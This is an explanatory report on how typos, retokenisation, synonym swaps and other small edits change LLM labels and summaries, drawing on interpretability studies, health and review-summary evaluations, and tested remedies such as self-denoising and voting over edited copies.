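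Researchers would also have to choose the added text carefully, because some text that looks like clutter is important. For example, a note at the bottom of the factory story might correct the number of job losses. If the article above it still has the old number, a good summary should use the corrected one, but a model that has learned to ignore text at the end of a web page would use the old one.

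## Evidence from inside the models

The experiments described so far compare a model's outputs before and after an edit. They show how often a label or summary changes, but not why one typo changes a label and another has no effect. To study why, researchers examine the numbers a model calculates between its input and its output. This requires a copy of the model, so the evidence comes from models that developers have released for download, most of which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

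### How a typo changes the tokens

A model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. For a common word, training has adjusted these numbers over many examples, but a typo often replaces the word's token with unrelated tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token. With a stray letter it becomes "youneg", which may split into "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age.

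They measured how much such typos reduce accuracy by having models name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model had answered correctly, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word of each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, to 93% for the 9-billion version and to 95% for the 27-billion version.

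They seem to do this by reassembling words. A model passes its tokens through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and units called neurons process the result. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when a text enters a model as single characters, whole words become recognisable again in the model's internal numbers. Removing the traces of these words made the model do worse on its task, so its later calculations depend on them. But those texts had no spelling mistakes. Reassembly alone is not enough to recover a misspelled word, because its characters do not spell the intended one.

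Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that repair typos. To separate the effect of a typo from the effect of extra tokens, they also split correctly spelled words, such as "young" into "y" and "oung". They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons whose activity on typos most exceeded their activity on normal and split text. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Model | Definitions | All neurons on | Random 0.5% off | "Typo neurons" off |
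|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | One typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | One typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

The researchers conclude that these neurons are important for fixing typos, but acknowledge that they may also process grammar and word structure. The table better supports this broader role. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching off the typo neurons reduced performance about as much on clean definitions as on misspelled ones. The models may therefore repair typos with the same mechanism they use for all text.

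### Changing the tokens without changing the text

A typo changes both a word's spelling and how it is split into tokens. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed only the split, which they call retokenisation. For example, they might give a model "probable" as "prob" and "able" instead of as one token. The spelling stays the same, so any effect on the model must come from the split.

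Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, whose developers had trained it only on text split into tokens in the standard way. To test whether it could use text with unfamiliar splits, they gave it a Wikipedia passage twice, first with new splits and then with the standard ones, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. They averaged −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average was about 2.5 for a passage without an earlier copy, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8%. After the re-split copy, it fell to 0.06, a typical probability of 94%. The model had therefore recovered almost all of the text despite the unfamiliar splits.

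They also measured how far the new splits moved the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. They re-split about half the tokens in programming problems and compared the last token's hidden state with its original value. They did the same with typos in about half of the eligible tokens. For both kinds of edit, the average shift shrank during training in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. The last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, which may explain the growth.

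The remaining differences were large enough to affect the output. On 164 programming problems, the model failed more often with new splits than with the standard ones. Typos caused fewer failures than new splits did, but this doesn't establish that the split matters more than the spelling, because the typos affected only the plain-English description of each problem and added fewer tokens to the prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos led to more varied attempts, some of which succeeded. A simpler explanation is that the typos disrupted the prompt less.

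The experiment therefore shows that a new split can change an output by itself, but not how much of a typo's effect comes from the split. It also covered programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not sentiment or summaries. (Models that read bytes instead of tokens have no such splits, although a typo would still change their input.)

### Following an edit through the layers

Synonym swaps and reordering mostly replace or move familiar tokens, so odd token splits cannot explain why these edits affect a model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced six kinds of edit through four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

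All six models in the study are small. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, according to *Beyond Importance* (2026), and the largest models have about 1.5 billion. The researchers only had the models process and continue 300 Wikipedia passages, and didn't ask them for labels or summaries. The results are evidence about how edits spread through a model of this type, but they don't measure how often edits change a current LLM's answers.

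The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 at an edit rate of 5%. The first measure is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one output into the other, divided by the length of the longer output. The second is the average of −ln(p) again, so a higher value means the model predicted the text worse.

| Edit | Change in generated text | Average −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
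| None | 0% | 3.9 |
| Random characters | 54% | 6.1 |
| Keyboard typos | 51% | 5.9 |
| Random words | 21% | 4.7 |
| Random tokens | 18% | 4.8 |
| Synonyms | 13% | 4.2 |
| Shuffled tokens | 11% | 4.4 |

The typo and synonym rates are not comparable, although typos seem about four times as disruptive, because the typo rate applies to characters and the synonym rate to words. At 5% per character, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one typo (1 − 0.95⁵), so typos affected far more words than synonyms did.

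The two measures can also disagree. At a rate of 30%, random tokens and random words changed the generated text by about the same amount (58% and 57%), but −ln(p) rose to 8.6 with random tokens and 7.4 with random words. Because of such differences, Chan and colleagues caution against relying on one measure of robustness.

Hidden states stayed most similar to the originals after shuffling and least similar after typos and random characters. The researchers point out that part of the apparent change comes from a flaw in the comparison, which matches tokens by position. If a typo splits "young" into two tokens, every later word moves along by one place, so the twentieth token of the edited text is no longer the same word as the twentieth token of the original. Random tokens and shuffling avoid this problem because they keep the number of tokens the same, but they are less like the mistakes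 people make.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) avoids the mismatch in another way, by slightly changing the numbers that represent one token without editing any text. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Its size was almost exactly proportional to that of the initial change. A typo replaces a token's numbers altogether, which is a much larger change, so the same pattern may not hold for real edits.

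Chan and colleagues also tested which attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 contribute to the damage. For each of the 144 heads, they ran the model on an edited text, replaced that head's output with its output on the original text, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. Restoring a head tended to help more if the head copies tokens, meaning that it raises the probability of whichever token it attends to. After allowing for each head's layer and overall strength, the correlation between copying and recovery of −ln(p) was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling.

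This makes sense, since a head that copies a name from the text will copy the wrong word if an edit has replaced the name. But the researchers do not claim that copying causes the recovery. They made these edits at a rate of 30%. The method does not work for typos or synonyms that change the number of tokens.

The damage from an edit depends on which token replaces the original, as well as on how many tokens change and where. This helps to explain why searches find so many more failures than random edits. The researchers used a version of HotFlip, the 2017 search method, to choose damaging replacement tokens, then put random tokens in the same positions. At a rate of 5%, the chosen tokens changed 25% of the smallest GPT-2's output and the random ones 18%. The chosen tokens changed more of the output in all six models.

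### When a shift changes the label

An edit can move a model's internal numbers without changing its label. Whether the label changes depends on the decision margin, the lead that the preferred label has over the next one. For two labels, researchers can express this lead in log-odds:

log-odds of "positive" = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of "positive". "Positive" is the more likely label when the log-odds are above zero. The table shows the effect of an edit that lowers the log-odds of each of two invented reviews by 0.6.

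| Review | Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Changes to negative |
| Enthusiastic | 3.0 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.92 | Stays positive |

The edit had the same effect on both reviews, but a test that recorded only the labels would count one failure and one success.

*FragileFlow* (2026) proves this point in general. If every label's score moves by less than half the margin, the label cannot change, because the top score's lead over any other score shrinks by at most the fall in the top score plus the rise in the other. For the lukewarm review, the label cannot change if both scores move by less than 0.2. Larger movements do not always change the label, since both scores may rise or fall together.

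The proof does not show how large the shifts from real edits are or how many texts have small margins. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured margins directly in six open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models did seven tasks in French, including rating Amazon reviews on a five-point scale. The edits removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos. The heavier versions affected about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typos.

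For each text, the researchers calculated the probability of every permitted answer and measured the margin between the two highest. They divided the texts that a model had answered correctly before the edit into four groups by margin. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the highest share of answers that became wrong, and heavier edits increased this share further. This is direct evidence that a small margin makes a text more vulnerable to small edits, although it combines all seven tasks and excludes texts that the model had already got wrong.

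With typos in about 10% of words, the three Qwen3 models lost 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points of accuracy when rating 160 reviews, or five to ten reviews. Five-point ratings may be especially sensitive because models give neighbouring scores, such as three and four, similar probabilities. Ambiguous reviews probably have small margins too, but Yu and colleagues did not compare the margins with disagreement between human readers.

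Their results also suggest that labels don't show all of an edit's effect. Under the heavier edits, accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.7 points for the largest Qwen3 model and 1.3 for the middle one. But the average −ln(p) of the correct answer rose slightly more for the largest model, by 0.023 compared with 0.018. The edits reduced the largest model's probabilities for correct answers at least as much, but changed fewer of its answers.

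A model can choose a label by a large margin and still be wrong. The smallest Gemma-3 model correctly rated only 38% of the unedited reviews in the typo test, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Such a model can confidently give the same wrong rating before and after an edit.

A label can change even when its margin is large. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers, some of them on film reviews, and changed the computing settings while leaving the text alone. Changes that affected only rounding, one source of run-to-run variation, altered labels only where the top two were nearly tied. They also varied the number of blank tokens that the program adds to make texts equally long. In the classifiers with GPT-2's design, this gave every real token a new position number and changed the label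 in about one in five comparisons, including some where the classifier had been confident.

An edit to a review is more like the second change than the first, because it changes the model's input. Adding "not" should overcome a large margin, and so might a typo in the one word that expresses an opinion.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, propose another way to find fragile texts, without editing them. For each text, their method finds similar texts and compares the distance between them in the model's first layer with the distance in its last:

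γ = distance in the last layer ÷ distance in the first layer

A large γ means the model separates two texts that started close together, so a small edit might have a large effect, while a small γ means the model brings different texts together, so its output might not reflect a difference that matters. The fragility score averages γ³ + 1/γ³ over a text's neighbours. It is 2 when the distances do not change and about 8.1 when γ is either 2 or ½, so a high score can indicate too much sensitivity or too little. The researchers report that attacks starting with the highest-scoring texts succeeded more often and with less effort, in models up to the size of Llama 3 8B.

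### Why summaries diverge more than labels

A model writes a summary one token at a time, so one changed token early on affects every choice after it, as Kasa and colleagues point out. Suppose a model summarising the factory story has written "The company", and "is" and "plans" are almost tied as the next word. It might go on to write "is closing its factory" or "plans to invest elsewhere". A typo that has nothing to do with the closure, the main point of the story, might make the model choose "plans" and leave the closure out of the summary.

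The number of choices matters as well. Suppose an edit has a 0.5% chance of changing each choice, independently of the others. A label that takes one token then has a 0.5% chance of changing. For a summary of 150 tokens, the chance of at least one change is:

1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ ≈ 53%

The 0.5% is invented for illustration, and real choices do not all carry the same risk, because a model usually gives one token nearly all the probability and only occasionally splits it among several. This variation makes little difference within one summary. If 140 of the choices could never change and the other ten each had a 7.5% chance of changing, the summary would have a 54% chance of changing. The variation matters more if some documents produce many close choices and others none. If half the documents had a 1% chance per token and the other half had no chance, only 39% of the summaries would change.

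Chan and colleagues measured changes in whole outputs, such as the 13% change in GPT-2's text after synonym edits. They did not measure how much of that change came directly from the edited input and how much came from earlier changes in the output. Researchers could separate the two by finding the first output token that differs, restoring the original, and letting the model continue from there. If the rest of the output returned to its original wording, the later changes came mainly from that one token.

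A changed token also does not necessarily change the meaning. The model has the whole document in its input at every step, so a summary that starts differently can include the same facts later. The 53% in the illustration is therefore the chance of different wording, and the chance of a missing or false fact would be lower.

If an edit has a 0.5% chance of changing each token, it would also almost certainly change something in 2,000 tokens of reasoning that a model writes before its label. Yet the two reasoning models in FLUKE's spelling test had no failures, so different reasoning seems to have led to the same label for those short film reviews.

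## Evidence from real text and systems in use

Organisations give LLMs texts that people wrote for a practical purpose, such as patients' questions, scan reports, care records and hotel reviews. Some researchers have edited texts like these to see how a model's outputs change, while others have compared outputs with the unedited originals.

### Errors in health text

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and a small classifier called BlueBERT. All three labelled the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the two LLMs also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi added typing errors, removed words, or replaced words with similar-sounding ones, such as "decease" for "disease". Each type of edit had three levels of severity.

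Joshi concludes that the models were notably robust, because performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results (56%). However, the 270 results come from only 72 experiments, because Joshi separately counted the four scores from each labelling experiment, including accuracy, and the three from each question-answering experiment. The results for sentiment were also worse than the results overall.

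| Task | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 6 | 37 | 53 | 12 |
| Medical abstracts | 13 | 58 | 34 | 3 |
| Questions about notes | 19 | 18 | 17 | 0 |

Only 40% of the sentiment results were stable or better, compared with 66% for abstracts and 69% for questions. Nine of the 12 largest falls in sentiment scores came from the GPT model. Ordinary mistakes can't easily explain falls this large. If half the tweets were positive, random guessing would get 50% right, so a model that began at 90% would have to do worse than guessing to lose more than half its accuracy. The model may have declined to label some damaged tweets, since its instructions let it say it could not justify an answer. Or it may have put nearly all the tweets in one category, which can sharply lower some other scores while accuracy stays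 near 50%.

Removing words did the most harm, lowering performance by at least 5% in 16 of 24 experiments, compared with nine for typos and seven for sound-alike words.

This result does not necessarily show a weakness in the models. Joshi removed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but set severity as a share of all words. At the 50% level, the invented sentence "The nurse was really kind to me and my son" would lose all five words of those types and become "The to me and my". A reader could not tell from this whether the writer was pleased, so the original label no longer applies.

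The test messages also had more typos than most real ones. Even the lightest setting put typos in 10% of characters, while earlier research that Joshi cites found that only about 14% of health searches contained any typos. The results are therefore better evidence about badly damaged messages than about ordinary ones.

Some of the improvements in score are misleading too. A model classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the dataset's label was digestive system disease. When an edit damaged the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label. Its score improved because the edit hid an important fact, though its first answer was arguably just as good.

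### Noise in radiology reports

In *Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification*, Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis found much smaller effects at the Mayo Clinic. They asked two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, to read 2,200 chest scan reports and decide whether each patient had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Half of the patients had one. The table shows the models' accuracy at the highest level of each kind of noise.

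| Edit | Version 001 | Version 002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| 120 characters removed | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| 64 symbols inserted | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| 50 words shuffled | 93.2% | 97.5% |

Shuffling 50 words raised the error rate of version 001 from 3.3% to 6.8%, a net increase of about 77 wrong reports. For version 002, the net increase was about 20. The two versions have almost the same name, so a hospital that tested one could easily assume that the results applied to the other.

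The kind of error matters more here than the number of errors. Version 001 missed 6.5% of the clots in the unedited reports, and these misses made up nearly all of its errors. The published results give the miss rate only for unedited reports, so they do not show whether noise led to more missed clots or more false alarms.

The task resembles sentiment analysis in that the model chooses between two labels for a text. But radiologists use fairly standard phrases and often state the main finding in both the description and the conclusion. If noise damages one statement, the other may remain readable, as in a long review with a clear opinion. The small drops in this study are therefore probably a poor guide to how noise affects short or mixed reviews.

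### Errors in totals and in single cases

An error rate that is harmless in one use can be serious in another. Suppose a model correctly labels a company's 10,000 reviews, of which 7,000 are positive. Small errors in the texts then flip 4% of the labels in each class, so 280 positive reviews are labeled negative and 120 negative reviews are labeled positive. These 400 wrong labels lower the positive share only from 70% to 68.4%, because they partly cancel out.

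If the company only wants to know whether most customers are happy, these errors hardly matter. If it calls every customer labelled unhappy, it will miss 120 unhappy customers and bother 280 happy ones. A trading program that acts on individual headlines has the same problem, because a later error in the other direction does not undo a bad trade.

Errors that all go the same way change the overall share much more. If 8% of the positive labels flip and none of the negative ones do, 560 labels are wrong and the positive share falls to 64.4%. That is 40% more wrong labels than before, but the share moves 3.5 times as far.

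The general formula is:

measured positive share = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the true positive share, a is the share of positive reviews that the model labels negative, and b is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. With p at 70%, a at 3% and b at 7%, the model gets 420 labels wrong, but the measured positive share is still 70%. A flip rate alone doesn't show how far a total will move. A company that reports totals needs separate flip rates for positive and negative reviews. Most of the studies of small edits do not give these.

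Errors also affect comparisons between products. Suppose 70% of one kettle's reviews and 60% of another's are positive. If 4% of the labels in each class flip, the measured shares are 68.4% and 59.2%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 9.2. When both products have the same error rates, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of positive and negative labels that flip. The first kettle still scores higher, but a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

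If the model's error rates stay the same every month, a real rise in complaints will still appear in the totals. But if the company switches to a new version of the model and the error rates change, the totals may jump even though customers feel the same as before.

### LLM labels as research data

Social scientists now use LLMs to label texts and then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in the labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 LLMs and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels supported.

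Baumann and colleagues varied the model and the wording of the instruction, but not the texts. Conclusions drawn from the models' labels were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models and about half with the smallest ones. These results show how easily wrong labels can affect a study's findings, but they don't measure the effect of typos or paraphrases in the texts.

The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones, which fits the kettle example, where errors shrink a real difference. Even when a model's labels correctly showed a significant effect, the estimated size of the effect was wrong in 41% to 77% of cases on average, depending on model size. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some ways of classifying ideology or the framing of an issue.

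Some of these errors come from the usual 5% threshold for significance. A few changed labels could raise the probability of getting such a large difference by chance from 4% to 6%, making the result non-significant even though the estimated difference has barely changed. The error rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to this threshold and was lower for large effects.

The wording of the instruction accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. But someone who tried several models and wordings and reported only the most convenient result could find a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, they could find a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. This resembles the gap between random edits and searches for damaging ones, because a choice with little effect on average can still determine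 the result if someone makes it after seeing the outcomes.

Researchers who use LLMs often don't check for such errors. Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending LLMs for labelling disregarded validation. They also found that using only 100 human labels kept the rate of false effects to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined LLM and human labels without a statistical correction. However, 100 labels are often too few to detect a small effect.

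### Unequal errors between groups

Errors are most misleading when they affect one group more than another. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 reviews, and 70% of each group's reviews are positive. The model labels all of the first group's reviews correctly but labels 8% of the second group's positive reviews as negative, perhaps because its members use a dialect or make more spelling mistakes. The measured shares of positive reviews are then 70% and 64.4%. With samples this large, a researcher would find a highly statistically significant difference in satisfaction that does not exist. Collecting more reviews would make the false result look more certain.

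In the FLUKE tests, rewriting film reviews in Singlish caused more failures than misspelling a word did, which is a reason to check whether models make more errors on text from some groups of people than from others. Spelling mistakes may also be more common among the people who most need a correct answer. Joshi points out that people who use health services are often tired, ill or cognitively impaired. If an LLM sorts patients' messages by urgency, its error rate for the most seriously ill patients could be much higher than its average. To find out, the operator would have to record errors separately for each group, using messages that the patients wrote themselves.

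An LLM can also treat the people in a text unequally. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with real records from a London council, in which social workers had described what help older people needed. Rickman made a version of each record with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two older summarisers, BART and T5, then summarised all 617 pairs.

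Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the summaries for men and women. Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models. Its summaries for men were more negative and focused more on physical and mental health, and they understated women's needs more often than men's. A negative summary could help the person it describes, because councils allocate care according to need. A woman whose summary makes her health problems sound milder might receive less help than a man with an identical record.

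The comparison may have favoured Llama 3, because Rickman used it to prepare the texts. It first copied every record, correcting spelling and punctuation, and then changed the gender. Llama 3 might summarise text in its own style more consistently. The corrections also removed the social workers' mistakes, so although the study uses real records, it does not show how typing errors in them would affect a summary.

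Rickman also had to discard one of the three programs intended to measure sentiment, because its scores for the original records and their gender-swapped versions differed significantly even though both described the same needs. Any bias it showed in the summaries could have come from the program itself. Anyone who measures the tone of summaries with a sentiment model could check for this by first comparing its scores for the original and edited source texts.

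People may also respond to such edits, so a fair test of a model needs a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides one for 800 clinical texts, including some with the patient's gender swapped or removed. For each of three treatment questions about each text, the researchers collected three human answers and three runs from each of four LLMs. With repeated runs, researchers can separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation.

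*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared LLMs with doctors on triage, which means deciding what kind of care a patient needs and how urgently. On texts edited so that they did not reveal the patient's gender, the doctors' average accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4o and 55.4% for the DeepSeek model. Measuring the effect of the edit requires comparing these figures with each one's accuracy on the original texts.

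### What a change of tone can cost

A summary that is more favourable than its source may lead readers to make a different decision. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which included the sentence-shuffling test, also measured how often summaries changed the tone of unedited sources. Six LLMs summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the two labels differed.

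| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average across the six models is 26.42%. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported 21.86% because it did not include Gemma and Qwen. All six are small or outdated, so the average is weak evidence about current commercial LLMs.

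Some of the changes may be labelling errors. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate 500 Amazon reviews from one to five and grouped the ratings into three classes, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, it would be wrong about exactly one of the two in 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, of pairs. The three most stable models changed the sentiment of reviews at about that rate. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is also hard to label. The number of false changes is therefore likely to be lower, but the 26.42% still includes an unknown number of them.

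The reviews were also unusually long. The researchers told peer reviewers that these were the 1,000 longest that fit within a limit of 4,000 tokens. They averaged about 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. A customer who writes that much about a product probably mentions both good and bad points, so a single sentiment label may not fit. One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and the researchers agreed that they couldn't tell whether people would have changed the tone less often.

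#### The reader experiment

To test whether a change of tone affects decisions, the researchers had people read either original product reviews or LLM summaries of them and decide whether to buy the products. They used only cases where the original review was neutral or negative and the summary was positive. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an article from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, reports 70 participants and describes the examples as extreme changes.

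People who read the summaries chose to buy in about 84% of cases, and people who read the originals in about 52%. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. Judging from the test statistic, there were roughly 700 choices, about ten per person. The test assumes that all the choices were independent, which one person's choices are not, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 32 percentage points.

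People were 32 percentage points more likely to buy, a relative increase of about 60%, but the paper's abstract and the university's article both give the increase as 32%. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the original reviews had very positive or very negative conclusions, contrary to the researchers' description. It also reports that the LLMs gave false answers about the products 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate test with news stories.

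The average effect of review summaries on sales is probably much smaller than this. Among the four models in the first version, only about 4% of review summaries changed the sentiment from neutral or negative to positive. If each of these raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because changes from positive to neutral, which would presumably put some buyers off, were more common. They affected 6% to 7% of reviews for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini.

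The reviews in the reader experiment were unedited, so none of this shows that small edits cause changes of tone. The closest evidence is the shuffling test, in which Llama 3 8B changed the tone more often, though some of those changes may have been justified. If a typo led a model to summarize a complaint positively, the reader experiment suggests that the effect on a reader could be large.

### Review summaries on a travel website

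In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) examined the AI-generated hotel summaries that TripAdvisor already shows to the public. They collected summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 customer reviews. They scored the texts with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 to 1, mainly by adding up the scores of positive and negative words.

The summaries scored 0.94 on average and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with poor or middling ratings, where it reached about 0.45, and for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism and could mislead customers where they most need accurate information.

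Part of the gap may come from comparing one summary with an average of many reviews. Suppose 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and the other 15 score −0.65. The average is 0.71, but a summary that described only what most guests liked could easily score 0.94 without exaggerating. It would leave out the 15 unhappy guests' complaints rather than make them sound milder. VADER's scores can't distinguish between the two, so someone would have to check which complaints appear in the summaries.

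The study also observed one website at one point in time and did not edit any reviews, so it can't show whether a typo or reordering the reviews would alter a summary. Hotels with few reviews would be the best place to test this, because each review makes up more of the input.

To trace a failure to the wording of a text, an investigator would need the exact input, the instruction and the model version. They would then have to submit the text several times with and without the suspected edit. TripAdvisor could do this for its own summaries. Outside researchers usually have only the reviews and the published summary, so they can rarely run this test on a deployed system.

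## Experiments with remedies

A company that finds its labels unstable can correct the input, combine the model's answers to several versions of it, or change the model. A good remedy would keep labels stable under harmless edits without lowering accuracy on unedited texts or making the model ignore edits that matter, but few trials have measured all three.

### Correcting the instruction

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, both now outdated. A search procedure edited the instructions but not the texts, choosing the edits that lowered accuracy most, such as changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment" or "Estimating the emotion". The models labelled the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, judged whether sentences were grammatical, and decided whether a passage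 answered a question.

The remedies worked as follows:

- **Self-denoising:** The model sees three examples of repaired instructions and then rewrites the damaged one. An iterative version repeats this until the text stops changing, up to five times. For a trained version, the researchers first trained the model on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts.
- **Ensembling:** The model writes five repaired versions of the instruction and labels each text with all five. The most common label wins.
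- **Representation alignment:** Extra training makes the model's internal numbers for a damaged instruction more like those for the original.
- **Perplexity smoothing:** Perplexity measures how improbable a text seems to a language model. A program replaces the words that affect it most and keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity.

The researchers measured the damage that remained as a performance drop rate:

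drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the damaged instruction ÷ accuracy with the clean one)

If accuracy is 90% with a clean instruction, a drop rate of 13.4% means that it falls to about 78%.

| Remedy | Drop rate, SST-2 | Drop rate, character edits | Drop rate, word replacements | Accuracy with clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 17.2% | 11.0% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
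| Ensembling | 8.6% | 3.7% | 13.0% | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 8.0% | 5.3% | 11.3% | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising | 7.7% | 1.6% | 13.0% | 80.0% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 6.5% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 80.0% |
| Trained, iterative self-denoising | 3.6% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 79.1% |

The last three columns cover all three tasks. Self-denoising removed most of the damage from character edits but only about a quarter of that from word replacements. This is plausible because "Evaluane" is obviously a mistake, while "Estimating the emotion" could be what the writer meant. Perplexity smoothing made things worse, perhaps because the most probable word is often not the intended one.

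The trained version did best overall, but its training pairs included edits made with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, the two programs that also made the test edits, so it might do less well on other kinds of edits. It was also worse than the untrained versions at repairing character edits, and it lowered accuracy on clean instructions by one point.

Self-denoising adds little computation here because one repaired instruction works for every review in a batch, whereas ensembling requires five times as many labelling calls. An analyst could also just proofread the instruction.

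### Correcting the text

Correcting reviews instead of instructions takes at least one extra call per review. LLMs are good at this kind of work. When Singh and colleagues had three annotators compare corrections by GPT and by people, the annotators preferred GPT's version 73% of the time on one set of sentences and 68% on another. But a correction that improves the English can still change the sentiment, as in these invented examples:

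| Review | Possible correction | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| This kettle is sooo good. | This kettle is so good. | Some of the emphasis disappears. |
| This kettle is sick! | This kettle is faulty! | Slang praise becomes a complaint. |
| What a grate kettle. My ears hurt. | What a great kettle. My ears hurt. | A pun about the noise becomes praise. |
| I would now recommend it. | I would not recommend it. | The verdict reverses, rightly or wrongly. |

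In the last example, "now" could be a typo for "not", and a corrector cannot determine which word the writer meant. Instructions rarely have this problem, because their purpose is known and the program can protect the words that name the labels.

The benefits for sentiment may also be small. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports sentiment accuracy of 78% with both noisy and corrected text, so the noise had done little to lower accuracy. In *Are Large Language Models Good Data Preprocessors?* (2025), three LLMs cleaned captions for a system that detects persuasion in memes. Only GPT-4's cleaning gave a statistically significant improvement, and the study could not separate the effect of correcting captions from the effect of discarding bad ones.

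Some models correct text without being told to. After researchers inserted noise characters into problems, Qwen3 wrote out a cleaned version in 67.3% of its responses, according to *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025). Some of these rewrites contained errors or left out important information. A user could label both the original review and the corrected version, and have a person read the ones whose labels differ, though these trials did not test that safeguard.

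### Voting over edited copies

A program can make several slightly edited copies of a text, have the model label each one, and return the most common label, instead of trying to restore the original text. The table shows how this might work with an invented lukewarm review.

| Copy | Label |
|---|---|
| The kettle is fine, thouhg it takes a while to boil. | Positive |
| The kettle is okay, though it takes a while to boil. | Negative |
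| The kettle is fine, though it takes some time to boil. | Positive |
| The kettle is fine, but it takes a while to boil. | Negative |
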